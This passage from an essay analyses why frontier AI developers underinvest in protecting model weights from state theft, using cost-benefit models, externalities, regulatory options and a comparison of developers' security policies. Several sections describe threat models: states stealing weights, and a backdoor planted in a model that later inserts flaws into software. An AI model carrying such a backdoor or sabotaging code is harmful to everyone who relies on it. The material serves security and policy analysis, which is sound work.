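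This timing makes the purchase harder to justify. A developer has to start paying years before it knows whether its models will be valuable enough to need SL5, and a half-finished secure data centre gives it no protection. Nevo therefore argues that the country should develop the tools for SL5 and decide later whether to use them, which he says would not in itself slow AI progress. The draft standard is meant to provide the same option. This is cheaper than permanent isolation, but it leaves the weights less protected until somebody decides to use the tools.

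Slower research could cost more than all of these. Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. She also thought that government security clearances took too long, that the companies depended on too many foreign engineers to exclude them, and that few of their engineers would move to the desert to work beside a remote data centre. She left open whether a company could serve customers at SL5.

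A small slowdown is enough to change whether security is profitable. If Anthropic lost 5 per cent of its sales because its models were worse, its revenue would fall by about $3.4 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. That is more than twice the cost of step B, before counting any savings from serving fewer customers. Competition makes this loss more likely, because customers can move to a rival that did not slow down.

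For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields which improvements in AI security mattered most and which gave the best value. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth, but neither was among the top six for value. The top three for value were a public library of security resources, specifications for testing defences, and plans for responding to incidents. Gekker and colleagues also call for public money for measures that companies "cannot justify commercially". Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

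### Whether money can keep a state out

All these calculations assume that enough money can keep a determined state out, which some people doubt. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for people who think that AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it. He calls this a reasonable view before arguing against it.

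History supports the pessimists' view. Brundage cites Natanz, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant that Israel and the United States sabotaged even though Iran had taken very serious steps to secure it. The operation, known as Stuxnet, reportedly cost around $1 billion. A frontier developer also has much more to secure than the file containing its model's weights. Ladish lists developers' laptops, email, training software, websites, customer interfaces and third-party code libraries, each of which may offer a way in.

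States can also reuse secret software flaws and footholds in networks, much as they reuse stolen personal data, so RAND expects each further operation to cost them little. A developer that tries to deter attacks through expense therefore has to make one more operation too expensive, and that operation may cost the state far less than building its whole arsenal did.

Another pessimistic argument is that even if total isolation and trusted suppliers would work, managers may decide they are too inconvenient, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Brundage agrees that a company couldn't tolerate a measure that halved the speed of research or made researchers leave for a competitor.

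His reply is to protect fewer things very well. Because weights are large and people seldom need direct access to them, he proposes keeping them in a data centre that they can't leave unless several people approve. Checks at both ends of every cable would let only certain kinds of data pass, and nobody could approach the chips without others watching. The most sensitive models would get the strictest version of these controls, while other models could stay convenient to use.

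Brundage compares this with the cryptographic keys behind secure websites. Some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, but their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. He also points to nuclear weapons, which governments have kept away from terrorists while keeping the weapons available for use in a war.

Cryptographic keys and nuclear weapons show that something can be both extremely secure and useful, but both are easier to secure than a language model. A key is tiny and does one simple job inside a specialised device, whereas thousands of chips have to work with a model's weights every second. Nuclear weapons spend almost all their time in storage, and governments pay to guard them without expecting a profit.

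The proposed check on outgoing data is hard to apply to a busy service. A service that sends customers a million tokens a second produces about four megabytes of plain text a second, or a terabyte in less than three days. A simple limit on the total would therefore have to be loose enough to let a whole model through. A thief would still have to hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers that remained useful to customers, which would slow the theft a great deal. Strict limits are more promising for a model that a company uses only for its own research, since it produces far less outgoing traffic.

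Brundage also thinks that developers shouldn't have to bear the costs alone. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for research on confidential computing, because the features available when he wrote in early 2025 did not work at the scale of a full commercial model. He also wants them to fund tested, freely available software that lets employees use a model without being able to copy it. Companies could then share the improved tools instead of each developing their own. The top priority in Gekker and colleagues' survey was a government strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which no company can buy. Such a strategy would reduce the number of attacks, whereas Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company could only reduce the chance that an attack succeeds.

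Small changes in these assumptions have a large effect on whether step C pays in the example:

| Assumption about step C | Private loss from state theft at which it pays |
|---|---|
| Costs $6bn a year and cuts the state's chance from 12% to 3% | About $66bn |
| Shared research lowers the cost to $2bn | About $21bn |
| All three steps together cost $23.4bn, as Ladish's guess implies | About $239bn |
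| Costs $6bn but cuts the state's chance only to 10% | $295bn |

If Brundage is right, a leading developer might buy very strong protection for its weights out of self-interest within a few years. The pessimists' view implies that even a trillion-dollar company would have little reason to buy it, because it would get too little protection for its money.

Brundage admits that his success would also be partial. He suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too costly, but takes comfort that a thief would still need computing power to use them. A state with large data centres and capable laboratories has that computing power, so it could recruit someone who knows how the model was made instead of stealing the model itself.

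## The harm that falls on others

The developer in the worked example stopped at step A because protection against states cost it more than it saved. That calculation included only the developer's own losses, but a theft can also hurt people who have no stake in the company. Economists call harm that one party's decision imposes on others an externality. A company that leaves externalities out will buy less security than is good for everyone else, even if it judges its own interests perfectly.

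### From a stolen model to somebody else's loss

A hostile state could use a stolen frontier model to search for flaws in the software that runs another country's hospitals, banks or power stations. Arnold warns that attacks after a serious breach at an American laboratory might target anything from financial markets to critical infrastructure. He also fears that espionage could help China build human-level AI first and gain military and economic superiority.

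Developers have also said their models could be dangerous. Mitch and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its latest Claude model could help someone develop biological weapons. Google strengthened its security when a Gemini model came close to being able to assist damaging cyberattacks.

Suppose a state copies a model, uses it to break into hospital software, and forces fifty hospitals to cancel operations for a week. The patients and hospitals bear the damage. The developer loses money only if somebody makes it pay, for instance by suing. To do that, the hospitals would have to find out that the attackers used a stolen model, whose it was, and that better security would have prevented the theft. The state will try to hide all of this. Meanwhile, the developer's customers get the same service and keep paying for it.

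In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives an example of an attack that requires no theft. A foreign state plants a backdoor in a model, a hidden weakness it can exploit later, and saves it for a war. Until then, the model works normally and the developer's profits are unaffected. When war comes, the damage falls on whoever relies on the model by then.

A sabotaged model could harm many people. Nevo cites figures showing that the share of companies using AI to manage their cyber defences rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024. Many companies also use AI to write software, so a sabotaged model could insert flaws into programs that stay in use long after the model itself has been replaced. The developer would probably lose business once the backdoor was discovered, but that might take many years.

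Chemical plants pose a similar problem. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a site covered by the federal security programme for such plants, according to Mitch and colleagues. If attackers blow up a tank of poisonous gas, the owner loses the tank and some production, but people nearby may die. Mitch and colleagues argue that companies may have too little reason to invest in security when a breach would hurt outsiders more than the company, and they think this applies to the theft of advanced AI.

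*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calls the result "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity. Better management would not solve the problem, because even a perfectly informed company with excellent managers would underinvest if they cared only about its profits.

### Adding outsiders to the Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, added other people's losses to the model of security spending. A company that looks only at its own loss still stops spending when −S′(z, v) × L = 1. Let E be the outsiders' loss, multiplied, like L, by the chance that somebody attacks. The social optimum, which counts everyone's losses, satisfies

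−S′(z, v) × (L + E) = 1

This requires more spending than the company's own condition whenever E is above zero.

In the earlier example, a developer with an expected loss of $1 billion did best to spend $250 million and accept a 25 per cent chance that an attack would succeed. Suppose outsiders have an expected loss of $8 billion from the same attacks. When the developer stops, its last dollar saves it one dollar and saves outsiders eight. If outsiders' losses are counted too, it should spend $1.25 billion, which would lower the chance of success to about 8 per cent. The total expected loss is nine times the developer's own, but the best amount to spend is only five times as large, because security spending has diminishing returns.

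Where the 37 per cent limit holds, it now applies to the combined loss of $9 billion, so the most that could be worth spending is about $3.3 billion. Gordon and colleagues say that worthwhile spending therefore rises by no more than 37 per cent of the expected external loss. That is true of the upper limit, but not always of the best amount to spend. With the same breach function, a developer whose own expected loss was $250 million would do best to spend nothing. Counting another $250 million of expected loss to outsiders would raise the best amount to $104 million, which is 41 per cent of the outsiders' loss.

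Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended the model further, partly to allow for attacks that better protection diverts to someone else. This could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because if a foreign intelligence service would be satisfied with any leading model, it may respond to one developer's extra security by attacking a competitor instead. The public then gains much less than the formula suggests until the other developers improve their security too.

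### What outsiders add to the worked example

For simplicity, suppose that only thefts by states harm outsiders. Step B (protection designed to counter states) costs the developer $650 million a year more than it saves and lowers the chance of a state theft by 13 percentage points, so it is worth buying for society if such a theft would do at least $5 billion of external harm. Step C (isolating the most sensitive work) costs $5.45 billion more than it saves and lowers the chance by 9 points, so the external harm would have to be at least about $61 billion.

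If the external harm lies between these two figures, society would want the developer to buy both A and B, but the developer will buy only A. If the harm is below $5 billion, the developer's best choice is also society's, and the profit argument's conclusion is correct. The argument therefore depends partly on how much harm a theft would do to outsiders, which nobody has measured.

### If a national champion gets the model

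The worked example assumes that a state keeps most of what it steals to itself. But many governments have a national champion, a favoured company that competes abroad. If an intelligence service gives the stolen model or methods to such a company, the developer loses sales. If this doubled its loss to $10 billion, the developer would buy step B out of self-interest.

The risk that a state will share a stolen model with a competing company is a good reason to expect profit-seeking developers to buy some protection against states. However, an intelligence service that wants a model to attack power stations gains little by sharing it with a company, and sharing it risks exposure. A backdoor planted for wartime gives a state-favored company nothing to sell. Some of the most harmful uses are therefore the least likely to reduce the developer's sales in peacetime.

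Lost sales are also a poor guide to how much harm a theft does. In the earlier example of a thief who resold a stolen model, $950 million of the developer's $1.25 billion annual loss came from lower prices, and its customers kept that money. A developer may therefore have a strong motive to prevent copying that mainly makes AI cheaper, and a much weaker one to prevent secret uses that could cost lives. (Lower profits could still harm the public later if the developer did less research because of them, and a government that wants its own country's companies to stay ahead would count them as a loss.)

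### If anger and lost trust bring the harm home

Anthropic has told investors that it could face regulatory action and lose business if a foreign state got hold of its technology. Such reactions make a company bear some of the harm to outsiders. If a theft did $50 billion of harm to outsiders, the developer would only have to bear a tenth of that, through fines, lawsuits and lost customers, for step B to be worth buying. A government could even respond by stopping the company from training new models, which might cost it more than the theft cost everyone else.

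Undiscovered thefts bring no such costs. If only one theft in five were discovered, the developer would have to expect a penalty of half the external harm for each discovered theft, instead of a tenth, to have the same reason to buy step B. A heavy penalty for known thefts could also discourage a company from looking for unknown ones. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a developer worth $100 billion has no financial reason to distinguish between a theft that would ruin it and one that would do a trillion dollars of damage.

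Farrow and Szanton examined legal cases to estimate how large external effects are and how far the law makes companies bear them. The law works best when victims know who failed to protect them. For example, the US health department publishes a list of health record breaches that affect more than 500 people, and patients affected by a listed breach can complain, sue or change doctors. But if a foreign state attacked a hospital with a stolen model, the hospital might never learn which developer the model was stolen from.

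### If open models are only months behind

Mitch and colleagues concede that there is little precedent for serious public harm from poor security at an AI company, unlike in nuclear energy or electric power. They also quote Meta's chief AI scientist, who called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous".

Open-weight models make the harm from a theft look smaller still. If the best of them are six months behind the leading closed models, a thief has only six months to do things he couldn't do with a free download. Step B would be worth its cost to society only if a state did more than $800 million of extra harm a month during that time, and step C only if it did about $10 billion a month. This is a serious objection to applying SL5 to every frontier model.

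It doesn't apply to a backdoor, though, because the damage depends on how many people use the sabotaged model, and an equally good free model elsewhere does not protect them. Stolen methods can also be useful for longer than six months. And a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a lot of spending. A 5 per cent chance that a theft leads to $1.2 trillion of damage is an expected loss of $60 billion, almost enough to justify step C.

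But nobody has good evidence for a figure like 5 per cent. The most capable models are so new that the lack of past disasters is only slightly reassuring, though that doesn't mean a disaster is likely.

### If defence is the government's job

On one view, defending the country from foreign states is the government's duty, so a developer that takes reasonable precautions and stops at its private optimum has done nothing wrong, just as a supermarket does nothing wrong by having no anti-aircraft missiles. IFP's *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal for building AI data centres quickly, holds that the government should help lower the costs when the government's own goals require companies to take risks faster. It also calls for a partnership between government and industry to improve AI security. Arnold likewise wants the government to treat security spending as a joint investment with the leading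 laboratories.

This is a reasonable view of who should pay, and it may well be fairer than expecting shareholders to fund national defence. But it also implies that profit alone doesn't produce enough security, since the public has to pay for the rest. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, from rebuilding.tech, asks for public help and says the AI and computing industry is underinvesting in security.

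Developers can't leave security entirely to the government either. Counterintelligence officers may catch a spy, but only the company can decide which employees have access to a model's weights and how its computers connect to the internet. The company also chose to build something that foreign states want to steal, and profits from it. The owner of a chemical plant is in much the same position, and a federal law that expired in 2023 required high-risk plants to protect themselves against sabotage and theft.

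### Changing the company's calculation

A profit-seeking developer weighs the cost of a security measure against the loss it would prevent, and is free to refuse it. A government that wants more security can lower the cost, raise the loss, or require the measure. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, interviewed 17 people from government, industry and cybersecurity, and described four approaches for AI. The last three columns of the table give their ratings.

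| Approach | What it mainly changes for the company | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Its freedom to choose, with fines that add to its loss | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Its loss, because refusing means forgoing government sales | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Its loss, through damage to its reputation | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
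| Self-regulation with government help | Its cost | Low | Low | None |

The ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which existing regimes work best, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies.

#### Government-enforced standards

Congress would pass a law making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, a regulator. Developers of the largest models, measured by the computing used to train them, would have to submit plans for defending against attacks by states. They would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and admit inspectors and government teams that test their defences.

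For the worst violations, Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that start at $10 million and rise by, for example, $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion over a year. They also suggest a cap of around 2 per cent of annual revenue, which for Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, would be about $1.4 billion. In the worked example, refusing step B saves the developer $650 million a year, so a fine of that size would persuade it to take the step. Refusing step C saves $5.45 billion, so the developer would rather pay the fine. To impose C, the regulator would need its other proposed power, to halt training until the developer complies.

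Even this approach doesn't aim as high as SL5. Its standards correspond to RAND's SL3 and SL4.

A rule for all developers would also ease the competitive pressure that Nevo blames for part of the underinvestment. If all developers must take the same measures, fewer customers can switch to a competitor that skipped those measures. But foreign competitors would be exempt, and Mitch and colleagues worry that strict standards could help Chinese companies.

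CAISI would also have to grow considerably. IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the agency needs at least $84 million a year just for the AI tasks the government has already given it. Other regulators have also been short of resources. The office that enforces American health privacy rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

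#### Authorisation for federal use

Developers that wanted to sell to federal agencies would need approval under an extension of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. They could avoid this by serving only private customers. The requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the data, reaching the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret and top secret information. None of the other three approaches would explicitly require that level.

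The developer in the worked example would accept step B if it expected at least $650 million a year in extra profit from government work, and step C if it expected at least $5.45 billion. For comparison, all AI-related federal contracts were worth $4.6 billion in August 2023, according to figures Nevo cites. They have presumably grown since, but the government would have to be an enormous customer to make SL5 profitable this way. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that very strict requirements could drive developers away and leave agencies without the best models.

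#### Industry-led certification

A consortium of developers could set standards, have independent auditors check whether members meet them, and publish the results. Joining would be voluntary, but members that broke the rules would publicly lose their certificates. Losing a certificate would hurt a company only if its customers, investors or employees cared about it.

The American electricity industry relied on voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. Its own standards body asked Congress for legal powers, which it received in 2005 after the country's largest blackout. Payment card companies also set their own security rules, but independent tests found that some scanners used to check compliance missed known flaws, so insecure businesses received certificates. However, developers know their own systems better than officials do, and Mitch and colleagues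 think companies may follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them.

#### Self-regulation with government help

The government could instead make security cheaper and leave the decisions to companies. It already sends teams to test the defences of some private companies free of charge. One of these teams spent eight months attacking a civilian federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two to three months. The government could also check whether people applying for sensitive jobs have ties to foreign intelligence agencies, which companies can't easily find out themselves.

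Sharing secret intelligence with developers would instead change their estimate of the loss. Managers who had underestimated the danger from states might then buy more protection, but they would still have no reason to count harm to outsiders.

The government is already helping to develop standards. Its standards institute, NIST, scheduled presentations on the draft SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3 at a July 2026 workshop (NIST 2026). Free testing may be harder to expand because budget cuts in early 2025 reduced the government's testing staff. Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to improve security only in particular areas and only at companies that choose to take part.

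### Nevo's public programme

Nevo wants the government to pay for much more of the work. The White House would coordinate a programme to develop everything needed for SL5. The military's research agency, DARPA, would fund tools that prove mathematically that software does what it should. Other agencies would trace the supply chains for AI hardware and possibly stockpile critical parts. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test strategically important AI systems by attacking them with secret software flaws, break-ins and deception, to find weaknesses before a foreign state did.

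The programme would also build secure data centres. Nevo wants to start with small pilot facilities, which could house a finished model in an emergency if its developer discovered that it was too dangerous to leave where it was. The government would own the full-scale centres, and companies would help run them, much as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The first stage may now be easier than Nevo expected. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models and says they can be built with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses devices that let data flow in only one direction. It would protect a trained model from theft, but not the methods that researchers develop and use elsewhere.

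Nevo's programme mainly lowers the developer's cost, but a modest subsidy would not be enough. In the worked example, the government would have to pay at least $650 million of the $1.5 billion for step B, and $5.45 billion of the $6 billion for step C, for the developer to agree to them. Having taxpayers pay doesn't reduce the total cost to society, except where the government develops a tool once and several companies use it. If nobody counted the external harm, subsidising step C would waste money.

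Nevo's answer to that uncertainty is to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. This makes sense if the danger could grow faster than anyone could build the tools. But he leaves open whether the government would require developers to use them, pay developers to do so, or let them choose. If developers could choose, each would still have to weigh slower research and inconvenience against its own losses, and one whose model would mainly hurt outsiders if a state stole it might well leave the tools unused.

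## Where developers' published commitments stop

Most frontier developers have published policies for handling dangerous models, and these usually cover protection against theft. If profit alone decided how much security a developer bought, its policy would likely promise strong protection against the criminals and competitors who could cost it sales, and little against foreign intelligence services.

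### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic protects its most capable models with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Some of the safeguards are meant to prevent misuse by customers, and the rest to prevent theft of the model weights.

The security standard is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses developers' safety policies at AI Lab Watch, quotes the exceptions. They include any state-sponsored programme that specifically targets Anthropic, for instance with a new kind of attack or through an insider, and about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic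 also excludes insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic's commitment covers a foreign intelligence service that tries stolen passwords on thousands of companies, but not one that specifically targets Anthropic with an attack built for the purpose. Anthropic's protections may well hinder a targeted attack too, since needing a second person's approval is an obstacle to any attacker, but the company doesn't claim to be able to keep such an attacker out.

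Anthropic set much the same limit in a Risk Report of August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of it, lists cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies as in scope. It lists sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with states that chain together new software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard needed to protect against these out-of-scope attackers.

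It also expects the job to get harder. New computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers gain from better models faster than defenders do. Anthropic's stricter customer checks and measures against distillation also make it more expensive to obtain a model's abilities through customer access, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. In the Gordon-Loeb model, the threat probability is fixed, but a developer that protects its sales in these ways raises the chance that somebody attacks its weights.

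### What changes as models become more dangerous

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists in one column what Anthropic plans to do by itself and in another what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second column unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused development to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research.

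For models like today's, which could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's recommendations nearly match its own plans. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft and plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's own plan differs from its recommendation to developers at the next threshold, where a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind. It recommends that developers then be able to withstand well-resourced attackers, which it says would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Its own plan is to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It doesn't promise to raise its protection against theft to SL4 unilaterally.

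The most demanding threshold concerns models that could fully automate the work of large, first-rate research teams, or speed it up dramatically. For these models, Anthropic recommends security that would prevent even people backed by top-tier states from using theft to help cause a catastrophe, and controls that would stop a malicious insider, including the chief executive. Its own plans are to run ambitious security research projects and to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It expects to lead the industry, but offers no guarantee.

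Even the recommendation stops short of RAND's top level. Anthropic again names SL4, whereas RAND matches SL5 to a leading state's top-priority operations. (Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who haven't accepted the same safety rules, so it could end up higher or lower.)

Anthropic does bind itself in some cases, which depend on its competitors. When it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations, its commitments aim to have it follow them too. And if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed. A delay would lose Anthropic the fewest customers in this situation, but it would also do the most for safety, because no competitor would be close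 behind.

This arrangement is looser than the one it replaced. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic dropped that promise without lowering any of its existing protections.

### OpenAI lists its controls

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its response to Californian and European rules, lists controls for unreleased weights that include encryption, multifactor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logs. Models run in closed environments with restricted outgoing connections, and OpenAI screens and monitors its staff.

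These measures are sensible, and OpenAI names insiders as a threat, but it doesn't specify a class of outside attacker or a RAND security level. It promises "appropriate" security, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI believes it could stop a criminal gang, an ordinary intelligence agency or neither.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets requirements for models that reach a High or Critical level of dangerous capability. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards during the development of Critical models as well. Stein-Perlman found the security standard for High models so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a company met it, though he thought it sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI had put off defining the security standard for Critical models.

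That omission became more pressing in August 2026. OpenAI said that month that it was rewriting the framework and that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The other developers

Google DeepMind is the only one of the other four to use RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as Stein-Perlman describes it, recommends a level for each dangerous capability, from about SL2 to about SL4. It recommends SL4 only for models that can do AI research with essentially no human involvement, and SL3 for models slightly less capable of this. DeepMind says these recommendations are for the industry collectively, and that whether it adopts them may depend on what other companies do.

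In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft aimed to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. It promised its strongest safeguards for models at its critical level, but acknowledged that the necessary practices still needed work. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. Meta promised in its February 2025 framework to protect its most dangerous models from hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. All three companies may have changed their wording since then.

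| Developer and date of wording | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded or left open | RAND level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own plan, July 2026 | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | States that specifically target it; sophisticated insiders | None named; close to SL3 for outsiders, lower for insiders | Plan to maintain or improve |
| Anthropic, for all developers, July 2026 | At higher thresholds, well-resourced groups and then top-tier states | Attackers bound by the same safety rules | About SL4 | Recommendation |
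| OpenAI, May 2026 | Insiders | No outside attacker named | None named | Commitment to "appropriate" controls |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Those matched to the level | Those above the level | SL2 to SL4, by capability | Recommendation |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups; insiders | States | None named; close to SL3 | Commitment for high-risk models |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | States | None named; SL3 at most | Stated aim |
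| Meta, February 2025 | Hackers in general | No class named | None named | Commitment, within commercial limits |

The comparisons with SL3 are rough because they are based on the attackers a company mentions and don't measure whether its defences work. None of these developers promises, on its own, to stop a state that specifically targets it.

### Whether this is the private optimum

Developers' published commitments stop about where the worked example put the limit, between ordinary thieves and states. Anthropic commits to protecting against corporate spies but not against targeted state programmes. Meta's policy comes close to stating the private optimum, since "commercially practicable" presumably means that protection ends where it would cost the business too much.

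Anthropic (2026) also mentioned cost when it explained its new policy, writing that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 unilaterally and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that this might not be true of higher levels.

Insiders fit the theory less well. An employee can take secrets to a competitor as easily as to a foreign government, and xAI alleges that one of its engineers tried to take secrets to a competitor. A developer that cared only about sales should want to prevent this, and in the worked example it does so in the first and cheapest step. Stein-Perlman adds that an exception for insiders also covers many other attackers, who can hack an employee's account and gain the same access.

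Anthropic's timing suggests another reason for the exclusion. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it widened the exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Stein-Perlman presumes that Anthropic had to meet the standard and couldn't do so under the old wording. If so, Anthropic wrote this part of its commitment to match the defences it had, and the exclusion would reflect what it could manage by a deadline rather than how much protection it would have been profitable to buy.

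A company's policy is also an imperfect guide to what it spends on security. A company may buy more protection than it promises, for example because it doesn't want to be held to a figure. Anthropic delayed a training run in 2026 to improve its security, though its policy didn't require it to defend against states. A company may also do less than it promises. Stein-Perlman thinks companies probably won't follow their current policies, partly because several reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without any.

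### Other reasons to stop there

Developers may doubt that theft by a state would do much harm. That could explain Anthropic's present position, because it recommends only precautions against opportunistic thieves for today's models. It can't explain the plan for the next threshold, when Anthropic would have concluded that its model could replace rare weapons experts. Anthropic already thinks every developer should have something like SL4 at that point, yet its own commitment stays at ASL-3 unless its competitors also adopt the stronger security. For companies that name no attacker at all, doubt about the danger remains a possible explanation. It would help to settle the question if they published estimates of what a stolen model could do and the level of security they think this calls for.

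Technical difficulty is a better explanation, at least for SL5. Anthropic cites RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. If difficulty is the obstacle, developers can be expected to adopt stronger measures soon after somebody shows that they work, even if they are expensive, whereas if the obstacle is cost, they will still decline to adopt them.

Anthropic has begun an experiment that may produce this evidence. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical security. The company wanted to learn how its main work would look under extreme precautions and how much productivity it would lose. In May 2026 it said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

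By October Anthropic was more hopeful. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity was lost. It had started to put some of the controls into its working systems and planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. It had done little on physical security. Anthropic was therefore planning part of what had looked infeasible five months earlier, in May, which suggests that the difficulty had been partly a lack of knowledge and effort. But running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research there, and Anthropic has not published its measurements. A small loss of productivity followed by wide adoption would support the technical explanation, while a large loss followed by a decision to leave researchers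 on ordinary networks would support the one based on cost.

Shortage of time is hard to separate from either. Anthropic postponed the first phase of the mock environment from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on a long list of more basic improvements. It aims to complete a strong majority of that list by 1 July 2027, expects to have met most of its goals by then, and hopes to be early. But it also thinks its models could plausibly reach the automated-research threshold as soon as early 2027, so the dangerous models may arrive several months before the improvements meant to protect them.

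A company that only lacks time should exclude fewer kinds of attack as it catches up. If Anthropic still excludes targeted state attacks in 2029, after the SL5 Task Force has made its designs available, lack of time will be a poor excuse. Even now, lack of time does not fully explain the exclusion, because Anthropic could gain some time by hiring more security engineers or training its next model later. It has shown that it is willing to delay training for a month or so.

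Legal caution may also explain some of the wording. A company that claims to be safe from foreign intelligence services risks shareholder lawsuits if it turns out to be wrong, and California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Such caution would lead a developer to promise less than it can do, and would explain why Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Developers also have a security reason to withhold details, since a precise list of the attackers they can't stop would help those attackers.

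If this explanation is right, the company's unpublished record should be stronger than its public one and include successful tests against state-like attackers that it chose not to advertise. Insiders could check this. Anthropic's statement that it doesn't meet the higher bar counts against the explanation, because a company that had quietly reached that bar would have no legal need to deny it.

Anthropic's explanation, that a careful developer makes the world less safe by falling behind, is the hardest to tell apart from profit. A company that believed this and one that cared only about money would both refuse an expensive measure that their competitors had not adopted, and both would accept it if everyone had to. The two motives would lead to different behavior if Anthropic were well ahead. Waiting would still postpone revenue, so a company interested only in money would be reluctant to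 do it, but the safety argument for hurrying would no longer apply. Anthropic has promised to wait in that case, and whether it did would help show which motive it was acting on.

Some of its spending already looks odd for a company that counts only its own losses. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which would help to expose an attacker who had secretly altered the model. Sabotage of that kind might cost the company nothing for years. (The check would not reveal a backdoor that was in the weights from the start, and it also protects the quality of a product that customers pay for, so the evidence is modest.)

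On present evidence, cost and competition explain more of the gap than doubt about the danger does, at least at Anthropic. Nobody has SL5 today because it is difficult, but difficulty is a weaker reason for not committing to SL4 in future, especially for a company that has told all its competitors to aim for it.

Stein-Perlman had asked for something like Anthropic's two columns. He wanted companies to say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fell short of it. He expected an honest answer to be SL5 for models that made a developer's staff ten times as fast. He reasoned that if a rival could steal such a model immediately, its developer couldn't slow down for safety without being overtaken. By his standard, even the plans for SL3 or SL4 were "very inadequate".

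### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can compare developers' policies but can hardly check their defences. Stein-Perlman argues that a developer can't simply demonstrate its level of security even if it wants to, so competitors have reason to suspect each other of cutting corners. That weakens any agreement to improve together, because each company would pay for expensive measures without knowing whether the others had done the same.

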